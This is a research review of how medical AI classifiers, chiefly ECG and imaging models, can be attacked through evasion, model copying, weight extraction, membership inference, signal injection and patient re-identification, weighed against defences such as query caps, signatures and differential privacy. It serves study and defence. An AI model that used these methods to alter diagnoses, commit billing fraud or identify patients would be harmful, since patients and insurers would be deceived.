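Nemoto, Rajapaksha and Perouli, in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models*, measured how a cap on queries affects an ECG attack. They used a more efficient label-only method against a replica of a well-known ECG network and stopped each attack at one of four query limits. By construction, the network mislabeled every altered recording, so the cap affected only how much the recording differed from the original. The table gives the distance between the two; a smaller distance means the change is harder to notice.

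| Query limit | Attacks | Median distance | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88 | 42.8 | 6.4 |
| 5,000 | 97 | 40.0 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 24.0 | 3.8 |
| 15,000 | 92 | 19.7 | 1.7 |

The researchers judged by eye that the best-disguised recordings, at distances below 10, were practically indistinguishable from the originals. The median recordings changed noticeably at the two lower limits, but at the two higher ones the changes could pass for ordinary noise. No cardiologist checked these judgments. A limit of 2,500 thus makes the typical attack noticeable but not the best ones, and a fraudster with access to many patients can choose the recordings that are easiest to alter. The experiment did not test a lower limit.

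Whether 2,500 queries is a lot depends on how many the user normally sends. Suppose a clinic sends 50 ECGs a day to an online classifier. An attack with 2,500 queries would take up its entire traffic for 50 days, and one with 31,564 would take nearly 21 months. If the service also required a patient's identity with each request and allowed ten requests a day per patient, even the 2,500-query attack on one patient's recording would take 250 days. Nemoto and colleagues suggest limiting queries in this way or charging for each one, but warn that these measures could shut out patients who need the service and that attackers can open several accounts. Opening several accounts would be harder for hospitals than for consumers, since hospitals usually buy under contract.

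How queries are capped also matters to honest outsiders. A hospital validating a classifier on ten thousand stored ECGs needs ten thousand queries, but only one per recording. A flat cap of 2,500 queries would prevent this validation, whereas a per-patient cap would hardly affect it and would obstruct the attacker much more.

Operators can also look for attacks in their logs. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed keeping a history of queries, because attackers typically submit long runs of nearly identical inputs. This can work very well against standard attacks; a later detector, Blacklight, reduced the success of leading ones to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

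However, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports that such detectors are highly vulnerable to attacks designed to keep the queries from looking too similar. *Blacklight* (2020), which introduced the later detector, found that the original one caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with several accounts might still succeed. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that harmless queries can also resemble each other, which can cause false alarms. This could happen often with ECGs, because a worried patient may well send five similar recordings in an hour.

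Returning labels instead of scores would block the universal patterns of Koga and Takemoto in their current form, but the two ECG attacks needed only labels, so withholding scores would mainly make attacks take longer. It would also prevent outsiders from calculating an AUC or examining the cut-off. Doctors would lose the confidence scores, which, as Koga and Takemoto note, help people decide whether to trust a particular result.

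### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can also use queries to build a copy of the model. Papernot and colleagues did this to make adversarial examples, but a competitor might want the product itself. Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, tested how well copying works when the attacker gets only labels, can make only 5,000 queries and has none of the original training data. One of their targets was a network that detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. They submitted frames from public ultrasound videos and trained their own networks on the labels it returned. They also had an early version of the copy label the thousands of frames they had not submitted, and used those for training too.

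The target classified 90.2% of the test images correctly, and the best copy 77.0%. The copy found nearly as many of the cancers (90% sensitivity, compared with the target's 93%) but raised more false alarms (76% specificity, compared with 90%). Raj and colleagues stress that the copy was more accurate than two radiologists, who scored 70.0% and 68.3%. That shows the target was worth copying, but a customer would still have good reason to pay for the more accurate original.

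For security, it matters more whether such a copy would make a good surrogate. The copy gave the same answer as the target on 77% of the test images, and another copy did so on 80%. The researchers did not prepare adversarial examples on the copies, so the experiment does not show how well attacks would transfer. However, 5,000 queries is less than a sixth of the number that Lam and colleagues' label-only attack used on a single recording, and an attacker who has a copy can practise on it without further queries.

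Raj and colleagues tried three defences against copying that deliberately distort the model's answers. None consistently made the copies worse, and when one did make them worse, the original usually became less accurate as well. Detectors that look for similar queries might catch some copying. The frames in this experiment came from only 64 videos, but a hospital analysing an ordinary ultrasound examination would also submit many similar frames.

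### Models shipped on a device

When a classifier runs on a phone, a watch or a hospital's own computer, the maker has to put the weights there too. Companies encrypt or scramble them, or compile the model into machine code that is hard to read. Measurements on mobile apps suggest that this often fails. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), one study found that 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models and that 66% of the protected ones were still extractable, so about 80% of the apps had models that were either unprotected or extractable. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, describes an automated tool that reused the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 popular apps (83%).

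These were apps of all kinds, and a medical company may protect its model better than most. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* also reports that more advanced techniques, such as reading a model out of memory, work in test setups but often fail on real apps. Compiling a model defeats many older tools, though one newer approach recovered 18 common models with 99% accuracy. Attacks prepared on the recovered models then lowered the targets' accuracy by an average of 89%. An attacker who recovers a model has white-box access to it, so the maker's secrecy has only delayed the attacker.

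How long the delay lasts depends on how much skilled work it takes to understand compiled code. AI models now do a good deal of skilled programming work, so reverse engineering should be getting easier, and older figures probably understate what an attacker can recover today. A maker can avoid the problem by keeping the model on a server, which also lets the maker log queries. But then patients' recordings have to leave the device, and the classifier doesn't work without a connection.

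### Working out whose records trained a model

Privacy is a separate and stronger reason for withholding weights. Membership inference is possible because models tend to be slightly more confident about records they were trained on. An attacker judges whether a model's confidence in one person's record is suspiciously high by comparing it with the confidence of reference models that the attacker has trained or downloaded.

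Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured how well this works for individual patients. They used seven datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, ECGs and emergency department records. For each they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so that every record was in the training data of about half of the models. The success of the attack on one record is then

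AUC = Φ( (μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²) )

where μ_in and σ_in are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence, measured in log-odds, among models trained with the record, and μ_out and σ_out are the same for models trained without it. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To take made-up numbers, suppose that models without the record are on average 88% confident (log-odds of 2), models with it are 95% confident (log-odds of 3), and both standard deviations are 1. The AUC is then 0.76. If training on the record raises the confidence to 99.3% (log-odds of 5), the AUC is 0.98 and the attacker is almost always right.

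Averaged over all patients, the attack did little better than guessing, but in every dataset it was highly effective on a few. Their number rose steeply with model size. On a set of 16,523 skin images, the attack reached an AUC of 0.95 or more for none of the images with the smallest model and for one in ten with the largest. (This dataset has no patient identifiers, so the researchers treated each image as a different patient.) Unusual patients were often the most exposed, presumably because a model can classify them correctly only by memorising them. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were nearly 13 times as common among the most vulnerable 1% as in the whole dataset.

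For ECGs, some patients remained highly vulnerable even when the attacker had only lead I of the 12, roughly what a watch records. *De-identification is not enough* reports an attack with an AUC of 0.79 on a classifier, even though the classifier was trained on clinical notes without identifying details.

The harm from membership inference depends on the training data. The attacker must already have at least part of the patient's record, and learning that it was used to train a model for the general population reveals little. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, consider membership inference in most cases a sign that a model may leak more harmful information, rather than a serious harm in itself. It matters more when a model is trained only on people with one disease, such as a model mentioned by Knolle and colleagues that predicts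 how well cancer immunotherapy will work.

None of the patient-level attacks used the target model's weights. They need only one score for the target record, so a cap on queries does little to stop them, and the attacker can hide any additional queries among ordinary ones. Rounding or truncating the scores is more relevant because it removes the fine differences in confidence. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* lists it among the defences.

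### Do weights leak more than outputs?

If a model's outputs already reveal whether a record was in its training data, publishing the weights may not increase the risk. *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) argued mathematically that, under certain assumptions, it doesn't, because the best possible attack depends only on the model's loss on the record, which an attacker can calculate from the output and the correct label. Some measurements support this. *MIST* (2023) found one white-box attack no more effective than the best black-box attacks, and *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) calls the two kinds nearly equal.

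Suri and colleagues reply that the 2019 argument assumes an idealised form of training. They show that under stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, the best attack also depends on the gradient of the loss on the record and on how sharply the loss curves around the final weights, both of which require the weights to compute. An attack they built on this result did better than earlier ones, though only in simple settings. The theory now supports the view that weights leak more than query access does, but how much more is uncertain for a large medical model.

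*Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for ECGs. It studies networks that turn an ECG into an embedding, a list of numbers that other software can use, and compares an attacker who sees one score per recording with an attacker who sees the embeddings, which anyone with the weights could compute. In a group of heart failure patients, with the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the share of training-set members identified rose from 0% with scores to 100% with embeddings for one network, and from 25% to 100% for another. For two networks trained instead to fill in missing pieces of the signal, the share fell from 60% to 43% and from 63% to 14%.

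These figures come from a small group, and the attacker with embeddings also had examples from known members. The non-members came from other datasets, so the attacker may have recognised the recording equipment rather than the patient. In the largest collection of recordings, the attacker with embeddings never identified more than 28% of members. A cautious reading is that access to a model's internals can greatly increase leakage when the model was trained on a small group of similar patients, which is also when membership is most likely to reveal a diagnosis.

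Weights may also allow an attacker to reconstruct training records. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) presents a method for classifiers built on a large public model, a common arrangement in medical imaging. Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Reconstruction*, found that such reconstructions can look like genuine training images when they aren't, so the attacker can't tell which are real. They tested only very small networks, however. If someone invents a better attack, a maker who offers only queries can round the scores or close the service, but one who has published the weights can't take them back.

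### What private training costs

Developers can reduce the leakage at its source with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the finished model. For any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models, the training procedure M has to satisfy

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

where δ is a very small allowance and ε is the privacy budget. (This ε has nothing to do with the size of an adversarial change.) A budget of 1 means that including a record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, leaving δ aside. With a budget of 9 the factor is about 8,100, which is a very weak promise on paper. In practice, developers limit the size of each record's gradient during training and add random noise, and both make it harder for the model to learn.

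In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) measured how much differential privacy reduces classifier performance, using 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. They trained classifiers from five sets of starting weights, with and without differential privacy. The table gives the average AUC.

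| Starting weights | No privacy | ε up to 9 | ε up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on other chest X-rays | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| The same, with private pretraining | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Everyday photographs, without labels | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Everyday photographs, with labels | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Random | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Strict privacy lowers the AUC by about 0.05 with the best starting weights. With ImageNet weights (the labelled photographs), the loss is 0.18, and on the smallest dataset, with 12,000 training images, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.59. A company with little data of its own would therefore need chest X-ray weights from somewhere else. The ones used here came from 153,255 X-rays of other patients, who have no privacy protection in the first row of the table. Protecting them as well lowers the AUC to 0.77, a loss of 0.10 compared with no privacy. If many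 companies start from the same public weights, transfer attacks may also become easier, as they did with ImageNet weights in the eye-disease experiments.

Knolle and colleagues confirmed that differential privacy reduces the attacker's success, and they are optimistic that it need not reduce accuracy much, citing work in which strong guarantees barely did. But they also found that at a privacy budget of 1, some patients who had contributed several records remained more exposed than the guarantee for a single record would suggest. Fully protecting these patients means applying the budget to each person instead of each record. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues applied it to each X-ray, so their figures probably understate how much accuracy would be lost by protecting patients who had more than one.

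## Experiments on raw signals: who can read them and who can alter them

### Reading and altering

People who can read a raw signal can copy the voltages, plot them and run other software on them, whereas altering the signal means changing the voltages before the classifier receives them. A system can let people read the signal without letting them alter it, as the Apple Watch does for phone apps. People who argue for restricting access to raw signals often don't distinguish between the two.

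An attacker has to alter the signal to change a patient's result. Reading a recording may reveal a lot about the patient's heart, but it doesn't change the label the classifier gives. An auditor usually needs only to read recordings. For example, a cardiologist can check whether the watch missed a case of AF by reading the voltages and comparing their own diagnosis with the app's. Auditors who want to test the classifier on other inputs have to submit recordings to it, but they can submit copies without altering any patient's record.

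Read access to raw signals helps an attacker, who needs the original voltages for a gradient attack and a collection of recordings to train a surrogate. But plenty of ECGs are already available for training. *ECG Biometrics with ArcFace-Inception* (Scagnetto, 2026) describes two open-access collections, with about 800,000 ECGs from a Boston hospital and about 11.67 million in the Harvard-Emory database. A maker that refuses to give patients their own recordings therefore barely reduces the supply of training data, unless its device's signals are very different from those of other machines.

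### Altering a stored recording

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a classifier of single-lead ECGs like those from a watch. They used the recordings of the 2017 PhysioNet challenge, which Lam and colleagues later used for their label-only attack. The recordings last from 9 seconds to about a minute, and 5,076 show normal rhythm, 758 AF, 2,415 other rhythms and 279 noise. The classifier was a 13-layer neural network that had won the challenge. Han and colleagues trained it on 90% of the recordings, and it was 88% accurate on the rest.

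The researchers kept the changes smooth, because the usual gradient attack left square-edged steps in the trace. They tried to make the network label atrial fibrillation as normal rhythm and give every other recording any wrong label. The attack changed the label of 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. If the recordings it had already misclassified stayed wrong, its accuracy under attack was about 23%.

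Two clinicians, one of them a heart rhythm specialist, then compared 250 pairs of original and altered recordings. On average, they judged that 246.5 of the pairs showed the same class of rhythm, so the changes that caused the network's errors would rarely have changed a human's diagnosis. In another test, the clinicians tried to identify the altered recording in each of 100 pairs. They succeeded 95% of the time when the changes were unsmoothed and 62% when they were smooth, compared with 50% for guessing. Experts who were looking for the smooth changes could therefore detect them slightly more often than by chance, but a busy doctor would have no reason to look for them.

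Han and colleagues also made 1,000 versions of one altered recording by adding small random changes and smoothing the result, and the network misclassified all of them. An attacker therefore doesn't need to get every voltage exactly right.

The attacker in this experiment had the network's weights, the patient's recording and the ability to replace it with an altered one. Yirka (2020), in *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack*, reported that the researchers thought the attack would be hard to repeat on a real device because it requires direct access. (The article also described the 74% as normal ECGs misread as AF, but the figure covers all the kinds of wrong label.)

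Needing direct access to recordings is a serious obstacle for a stranger on the internet, but much less of one for people who handle ECGs at work. *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a cardiologist who alters patients' recordings before an insurer's software checks them. It also considers an intruder who intercepts recordings on their way from a home monitor to a cloud classifier. The paper's attack on stored recordings, which also used the model's weights, succeeded 99.9% of the time.

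Anyone who can alter a file can more simply replace the recording with one from a patient who really has AF. This works even if the classifier is perfect, and hiding the weights, architecture or training data doesn't prevent it. Chen and colleagues point out that a system can catch such swaps by comparing each new ECG with the patient's earlier ones, because ECGs differ from person to person almost as fingerprints do. An adversarial example would pass this check because it keeps the patient's own pattern, but a fraudster has little reason to craft one where nobody makes the check.

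### Altering the signal during the recording

An attacker who cannot reach the stored file might instead interfere with the measurement. Chen and colleagues explain that this is harder because the attacker doesn't know exactly when the recording will start or what the patient's heartbeat will look like, the device filters out some frequencies, and the attacker has to be near the patient. In a simulation that included shifted timing and filtering, their attack still succeeded 99.64% of the time. They lacked the equipment to try it on a real device.

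In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) wired a signal generator into an ECG sensor attached to a healthy volunteer, so that the interference joined the heart's signal before the device digitised it. They had the weights of the classifier, which labelled single beats instead of whole recordings, and tried to make it report one of two kinds of abnormal beat. When they added the interference to stored beats, the classifier gave the intended label 65.4% of the time for one kind and 56.2% for the other.

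On the live signal, the attack did much worse. Each trial lasted two minutes and included 40 injections. Over ten trials for each kind of abnormal beat, the classifier detected an average of about five extra beats per trial of one kind and three of the other, which are success rates of roughly 12% and 8%. With no attack, it already misclassified about 12 of the volunteer's 150 normal beats as the kind that was easier to fake, so the attack added fewer false alarms than the classifier produced on its own.

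The interference was also conspicuous, peaking at 19% of the height of a beat for one kind and 40% for the other. Ono and colleagues accept that a specialist looking at the trace might well become suspicious. They conclude that the attack requires physical access to the device and inside knowledge of the classifier, which makes hospital staff the most likely culprits. They tried only to create false alarms, not to hide a disease.

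Keeping the weights secret probably helps against this kind of attack, since it rarely worked even when the attackers had the weights. But the success rate was low partly because the attack used a prototype whose timing and scaling the researchers thought they could improve. Waseda University's *A paper got accepted!* announces their follow-up journal article, *Adversarial Beats*, which appeared in January 2026.

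The attack that Jia and Liao published in December 2025 deals with two of the obstacles. It adds one fixed pattern to every patient's 12-lead ECG, so the attacker doesn't need to read the recording first. The pattern contains only slow, smooth changes of the kind a heart can produce, which a device's filters should be less likely to remove. It changed 82% of labels on the network used to prepare it, but only 58% and 31% on two networks with other architectures, so the attack was less effective without the right architecture. When the patients came from other datasets, the rate was 29% or 35%.

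These changes are easy to see, reaching 0.1 millivolts in some leads and 0.2 in others, or one to two millimetres on standard ECG paper. Jia and Liao made them resemble disease instead of trying to hide them. In 90% of the successful attacks, the network reported a heart attack because the pattern imitated the raised stretch of the trace that cardiologists also look for. The doctor may therefore be fooled too, which makes the attack closer to a forgery than to an adversarial example. A clinic could use it to bill for unnecessary treatment, but it would not help a patient hide an illness from a life insurer.

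Jia and Liao tested the pattern only on digital recordings, so nobody yet knows how well it would work on the kind of hardware that stopped most of Ono and colleagues' injections. They also found a defence that needs no secrecy. A network trained on ordinary adversarial examples withstood the pattern 90% of the time. A second network, trained on a mixture that included Jia and Liao's own forgeries, withstood it equally often but classified only 71% of unaltered recordings correctly.

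### Certifying the signal instead of hiding it

Han and colleagues propose a different protection, in which the platforms that collect and analyse ECGs certify that nobody has tampered with a recording between the device and the analysis. They did not build such a system, but it could rely on digital signatures, which banks and software companies already use.

Suppose a watch contains a chip with a secret key. When a recording ends, the watch calculates a digest, a short number that depends on all 15,000 voltages, and the chip signs it with the key. The classifier recalculates the digest from the file it receives and uses the matching public key to check it against the signature. If someone has changed even one voltage by a thousandth of a millivolt, the digest no longer matches and the classifier can reject the file. A clinic employee who edits the recording can't sign the edited version,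 because the secret key never leaves the watch.

The protection is equally strong however many people can read the recording and however much an attacker knows about the model, because any altered file fails the check. Only the key has to stay secret, as Kerckhoffs recommended. By contrast, Han and colleagues warn that training a model on adversarial examples protects it only against known attacks.

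A signature can also prevent swapped recordings if the watch signs the time and its own serial number along with the voltages. The signature doesn't show who was wearing the watch, so the system would still have to compare the ECG with the patient's earlier ones.

A signature can only reveal changes made after the device signs the recording. Ono and colleagues added their interference before that point, so the device would have signed a trace that already contained it. Signatures also don't protect against a dishonest manufacturer. Hospital software routinely filters a recording or converts it to another format, and either change invalidates the signature. Each program would therefore have to pass on the signed original or sign its own output with a note of what it changed.

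A badly designed signature check could also shut out auditors. Hospitals' stored ECGs are unsigned, so hospitals could not use them to test a classifier that accepted only signed files. The maker could let the classifier process unsigned files but mark the results as unverified. An insurer would refuse to pay on an unverified result, but a researcher could still use it to measure accuracy.

### Identifying patients by their heartbeat

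Privacy is a better reason to restrict access to raw ECGs, because someone can do harm just by reading them. Hospitals often share ECGs for research after removing names and other identifiers, but the shape of the trace can still identify the patient.

Macierzanka, Sau and colleagues (2025), in *Siamese neural network-enhanced electrocardiography can re-identify anonymized healthcare data*, used 864,283 ECGs from 72,455 patients of a Boston hospital. They trained a network to turn each 12-lead ECG into a list of 128 numbers, so that ECGs from the same person have lists that are close together. They then imagined an intruder who has one ECG from a known person and tries to find the only ECG from that person in an anonymised dataset by picking the closest match. The table shows how often the intruder picked the right person in 21,737 trials on patients the network had not seen in training.

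| ECGs in the dataset | Using the ECG alone | Also knowing sex and age to the decade | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.2% | 91.4% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 62.6% | 78.4% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 45.0% | 60.6% | 0.01% |
| 20,000 | 40.0% | 54.7% | 0.005% |

An intruder could often tell which matches to trust. If the closest ECG is much closer than the second closest, the match is probably right. In searches among 1,000 ECGs, this gap exceeded the researchers' threshold 29% of the time, and 98.7% of those matches were correct. Patients with normal ECGs were easier to find than patients with AF or other abnormalities, presumably because disease obscures some of a heartbeat's individual features.

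Scagnetto trained a network on patients in Trieste, Italy, and used it to identify patients in American hospitals. It matched 83% of ECGs to the right person in a group of 63,895 patients and 69% in a group of 118,756. An intruder can therefore train the network on one hospital's patients and use it on another's. These rates are higher than those of Macierzanka and colleagues despite the larger groups, perhaps partly because many patients had several other ECGs in the collection and any of them counted as a match.

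Matching two ECGs from the same person gets harder as the time between them grows. In a test with about 14,500 patients and a single matching ECG for each, Scagnetto's success rate was 79% when the two recordings were a year apart and 64% when they were five years apart. On the other American dataset, it fell from 69% to 56%.

In all these tests the person was certain to be in the dataset, which a real attacker often wouldn't know. Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, using data from just over 100 people in five public collections. Their headline accuracy is 85%, but it was 74% in the test they call realistic, where the attacker didn't know who was in the data. At the threshold they recommend, the software classed 15.6% of unknown people as known and 12.8% of known people as unknown.

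Those error rates make matches much less reliable when most of the people are strangers. Suppose an intruder checks 1,000 ECGs, 50 of them from people they have on file. The software recognises about 44 of the 50 but also falsely matches about 148 of the other 950, so fewer than one match in four is genuine. The experiment was also small, and the five collections came from different equipment, which may have made some people easier to tell apart.

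*Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* uses the term "pseudo-reidentification" because the studies of this kind that it reviews all used databases without real identities. They matched recordings to each other, not to names. To identify someone, an intruder would need an ECG with a name attached, for instance from a leaked hospital file or a wearable device. The intruder could then learn whatever else the dataset contains about that person, which Macierzanka and colleagues note can include their medical history and genetic data.

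Wang, one of the researchers behind the linkage attack, told Help Net Security that regulators should treat ECGs as biometric data (*Your heartbeat could reveal your identity, even in anonymized datasets*). Institutions would then share them under controlled-access agreements and remove or blur details such as exact times and device identifiers. That seems sensible for large research datasets, but an auditor still needs to know each device's model to check whether a classifier does worse on some devices.

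None of this justifies withholding a heart recording from the patient who produced it, since the patient and the hospital treating them already know whose it is. The privacy risk comes from publishing many people's recordings together, and controlled access can reduce that risk while still giving auditors the signal.

### What outsiders lose without the waveform

Without digital waveforms, outsiders can't rerun a classifier on the same recordings, try another classifier on them or find out why two devices disagree. Suppose 200 people wear a watch and a chest patch at the same time, and the devices give different labels for 20 of them. If the makers release only the labels, a tester can't tell whether the patch recorded a poor signal or its software misread a good one. If they also release the waveforms, cardiologists can examine both recordings for each of those 20 people. If the patch's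 waveform is clear and shows atrial fibrillation but the patch reported a normal rhythm, its classifier made the mistake.

Hospitals often lack readable copies of their own patients' ECG signals. *Deep Learning Applications in 12-lead Electrocardiogram and Echocardiogram* (Nakayama, Yagi and Goto, 2024) reports that most large US vendors store the measured voltages in a proprietary format and sell the software that converts them to a readable one. Japan has a standard format for medical waveforms, but vendors there still use their own formats and charge a substantial fee for conversion. A fraudulent clinic can pay for the converter as easily as an honest one, so these restrictions don't stop it from altering the signal. The cost falls mostly on researchers with small budgets.

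Many hospitals keep ECGs only as printed pages, scanned images or PDFs, so researchers have built classifiers that read pictures of ECGs. Nakayama and colleagues point out that vendors arrange the 12 leads differently on the page, so a model may confuse one lead with another. They also warn that a model may base its answer on the patient details printed above the trace instead of the trace itself, and that a human observer might not notice.

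Some PDFs store an ECG trace as a line through thousands of points, so the file holds the coordinates of each point. In *Direct Reconstruction of High-Fidelity Electrocardiogram Signals From Vector-Based PDF Files*, Shie, Huang and colleagues (2026) used these coordinates to recover voltages from 50,000 PDFs made by GE HealthCare's MUSE system at a hospital in Taiwan. The recovered voltages differed from the original signals by less than 0.001 millivolts on average. The method works only on files that contain such coordinates, and the researchers designed it for one company's layout. Scanned pages require image processing, which is slower and less accurate.

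Even a perfect reconstruction recovers only the signal shown in the PDF. The Taiwanese hospital uses the standard layout, which shows one lead for the full 10 seconds and the other eleven for 2.5 seconds each, so the PDF contains less than a third of the original recording. A researcher could check the rhythm from the long lead but could not properly rerun a classifier that expects 10 seconds from all 12 leads.

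A PDF also protects privacy poorly. Macierzanka and colleagues' network identified people from a single averaged heartbeat per lead, and a 2.5-second trace usually contains two or three beats. A hospital that shares PDFs instead of waveforms therefore probably still gives an intruder most of what they need to identify patients, while making an auditor's work much harder.

### Getting data out of a device

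Apple and Google let users pass their watch recordings to other apps, but makers of implants have tended to keep the signals within the company and its research partners. *Dynamic risk stratification of worsening heart failure* describes a data warehouse in which the device maker Medtronic holds continuous ECGs from monitors implanted under the skin. A third party identified which patients also appeared in a large database of US health records and combined the two datasets without revealing names. Researchers then used the combined data to develop an algorithm that predicts worsening heart failure. This is a good example of controlled access for research, but it doesn't give patients their own signals.

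Some patients have tried to get the raw signals from their own devices. Hugo Campos, who has an implanted defibrillator, campaigned for years for access to the data it collects. One obstacle was the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to break the digital locks on copyrighted material and can apply even to a device in their own body. The Librarian of Congress may grant three-year exemptions. Campos and three others asked for one for medical devices, and in 2015 the Librarian allowed patients to bypass the locks on data from their own implants. The 2021 exemption extended this to devices outside the body and to people acting on a patient's behalf. The current exemption runs from October 2024 to October 2027.

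The exemption permits reading only, because its sole purpose is to let patients obtain their own data. It doesn't require manufacturers to hand anything over or explain their file formats, so a patient may still need an expert to decode the recording. Other laws, including those on computer crime and medical privacy, still apply.

A separate exemption covers good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, provided the work takes place in a setting designed to avoid harm. It lets a researcher who buys a heart monitor get past its locks to look for security flaws. It less clearly covers a researcher who wants to know whether the monitor misses atrial fibrillation in older patients, because inaccuracy is not obviously a security flaw.

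## Incident records: how often clinical systems are attacked, and who finds the flaws

### Who would gain from a wrong label

An attack that succeeds 98% of the time in a laboratory does no harm if nobody attempts it in practice. Whether anyone does depends partly on how much they could gain from a wrong label. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, tried to identify who would profit from such errors.

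In American medical billing, a clinic sends an insurer codes for the patient's condition and treatment, and software helps decide whether to pay. Medical fraud is a $250 billion industry, by one estimate. Upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service than the patient received, is common. Other practices are harder to condemn. For example, the Endocrine Society advised doctors treating obese patients to bill for the component diseases of metabolic syndrome, such as high blood pressure, rather than for the syndrome itself, which insurers would probably refuse to cover. The submitted codes are all accurate, but the doctor has chosen them to influence the payment decision.

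Finlayson and colleagues expect the same behaviour to spread to images as insurers begin asking for them. If an insurer pays for removing a mole only when a classifier labels it malignant, a dermatologist has a reason to alter the photograph. A company testing a drug could add adversarial noise to the scans taken after treatment so that the software measures an improvement. A doctor might also reword a patient's notes to keep a risk score from blocking a painkiller the patient badly needs.

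Insurers have the opposite incentive. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, an earlier preprint by Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), describes an imagined insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier finds diabetic retinopathy. The insurer alters mildly positive images to reduce the number of operations. These scenarios are all hypothetical, but the motives are real. The preprint mentions a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures, none of which required fooling a classifier.

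### Easier ways to cheat

An adversarial example would be a poor first choice for most of these people. A false billing code takes seconds to enter and requires no knowledge of machine learning. If the insurer demands a photograph, Finlayson and colleagues expect fraudsters to first send a photo of someone else's mole, just as a clinic could swap ECG recordings. They expect fraudsters to alter the patient's own image only once insurers check for swaps.

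Where insurers do make that check, an adversarial example has an advantage over altered codes. Bortsova and colleagues think this kind of fraud could be harder to detect, and according to the 2018 preprint, a fraudster could alter only borderline cases, on which experts already disagree.

But an altered image can also leave better evidence than a false billing code. If the camera stores a digest of each photograph when it is taken, as Finlayson and colleagues suggest, an investigator can prove that the file changed afterwards. A doctor accused of upcoding can claim a difference of judgement, but that defence is hard to make for adversarial noise. Turning the camera to an angle that fools the classifier would be much easier to explain, and the digest would not reveal it.

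Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that digests would also stop doctors from correcting the software's mistakes. Slee calls an input chosen to correct a mistake a workaround. When nobody knows the true diagnosis, a workaround looks just like an attack. This objection is stronger for notes and billing codes, which doctors have to interpret, than for pixels. It also complicates incident records, since a hospital that caught a doctor rewording notes to get a prescription approved might not call it an attack. Slee also complains that Finlayson and colleagues concentrate on cheating by doctors and neglect cheating by insurers.

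### One report, from an anonymous site

Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. In late 2026, one query of PubMed (a database of medical papers), one news query and two web queries found one report of an attack on a clinical classifier in use. The queries did not cover the AI Incident Database, FDA recalls, advisories from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, or MITRE ATLAS (a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems), so they could easily have missed a case recorded only in those sources.

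AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* describes an attack on an NHS trust in the east of England, "confirmed" in May 2026. An intruder supposedly used a compromised service account to reach the software that passes chest X-rays to a screening classifier. To make the classifier miss disease, the intruder added the same pattern to an estimated 340 to 400 images over about six weeks, changing no pixel by more than 4 brightness steps out of 255. The vendor noticed an odd distribution of confidence scores. Radiologists were reading every image anyway, which appears to have limited the harm.

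This account is doubtful and shouldn't count as a confirmed attack until someone corroborates it. The site is anonymous and names neither the trust nor the vendor, and the searches found no confirmation from a regulator or a news organisation. Other incidents described by AI Security Wire involve an unnamed insurer, law firm and wealth manager. The technical details are also hard to reconcile. The pattern was meant to produce confident negative results, but the vendor reportedly noticed scores in the middle of the range, which a pattern that only half worked could explain. Koga and Takemoto had found it hard to make sick patients look healthy without the model's weights, and the report does not explain how the intruder managed it.

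Even if the report is true, it is weak evidence for or against hiding the weights, because it is unclear what the intruder knew about the model. It would better support signing images, because the platform reportedly accepted files without checking that they matched the originals, and the account could write to the folder where they were queued.

Reviews of attacks outside medicine have also found few real attackers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real-world cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice. In network security, where classifiers detect intruders, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense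 Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites that finding.

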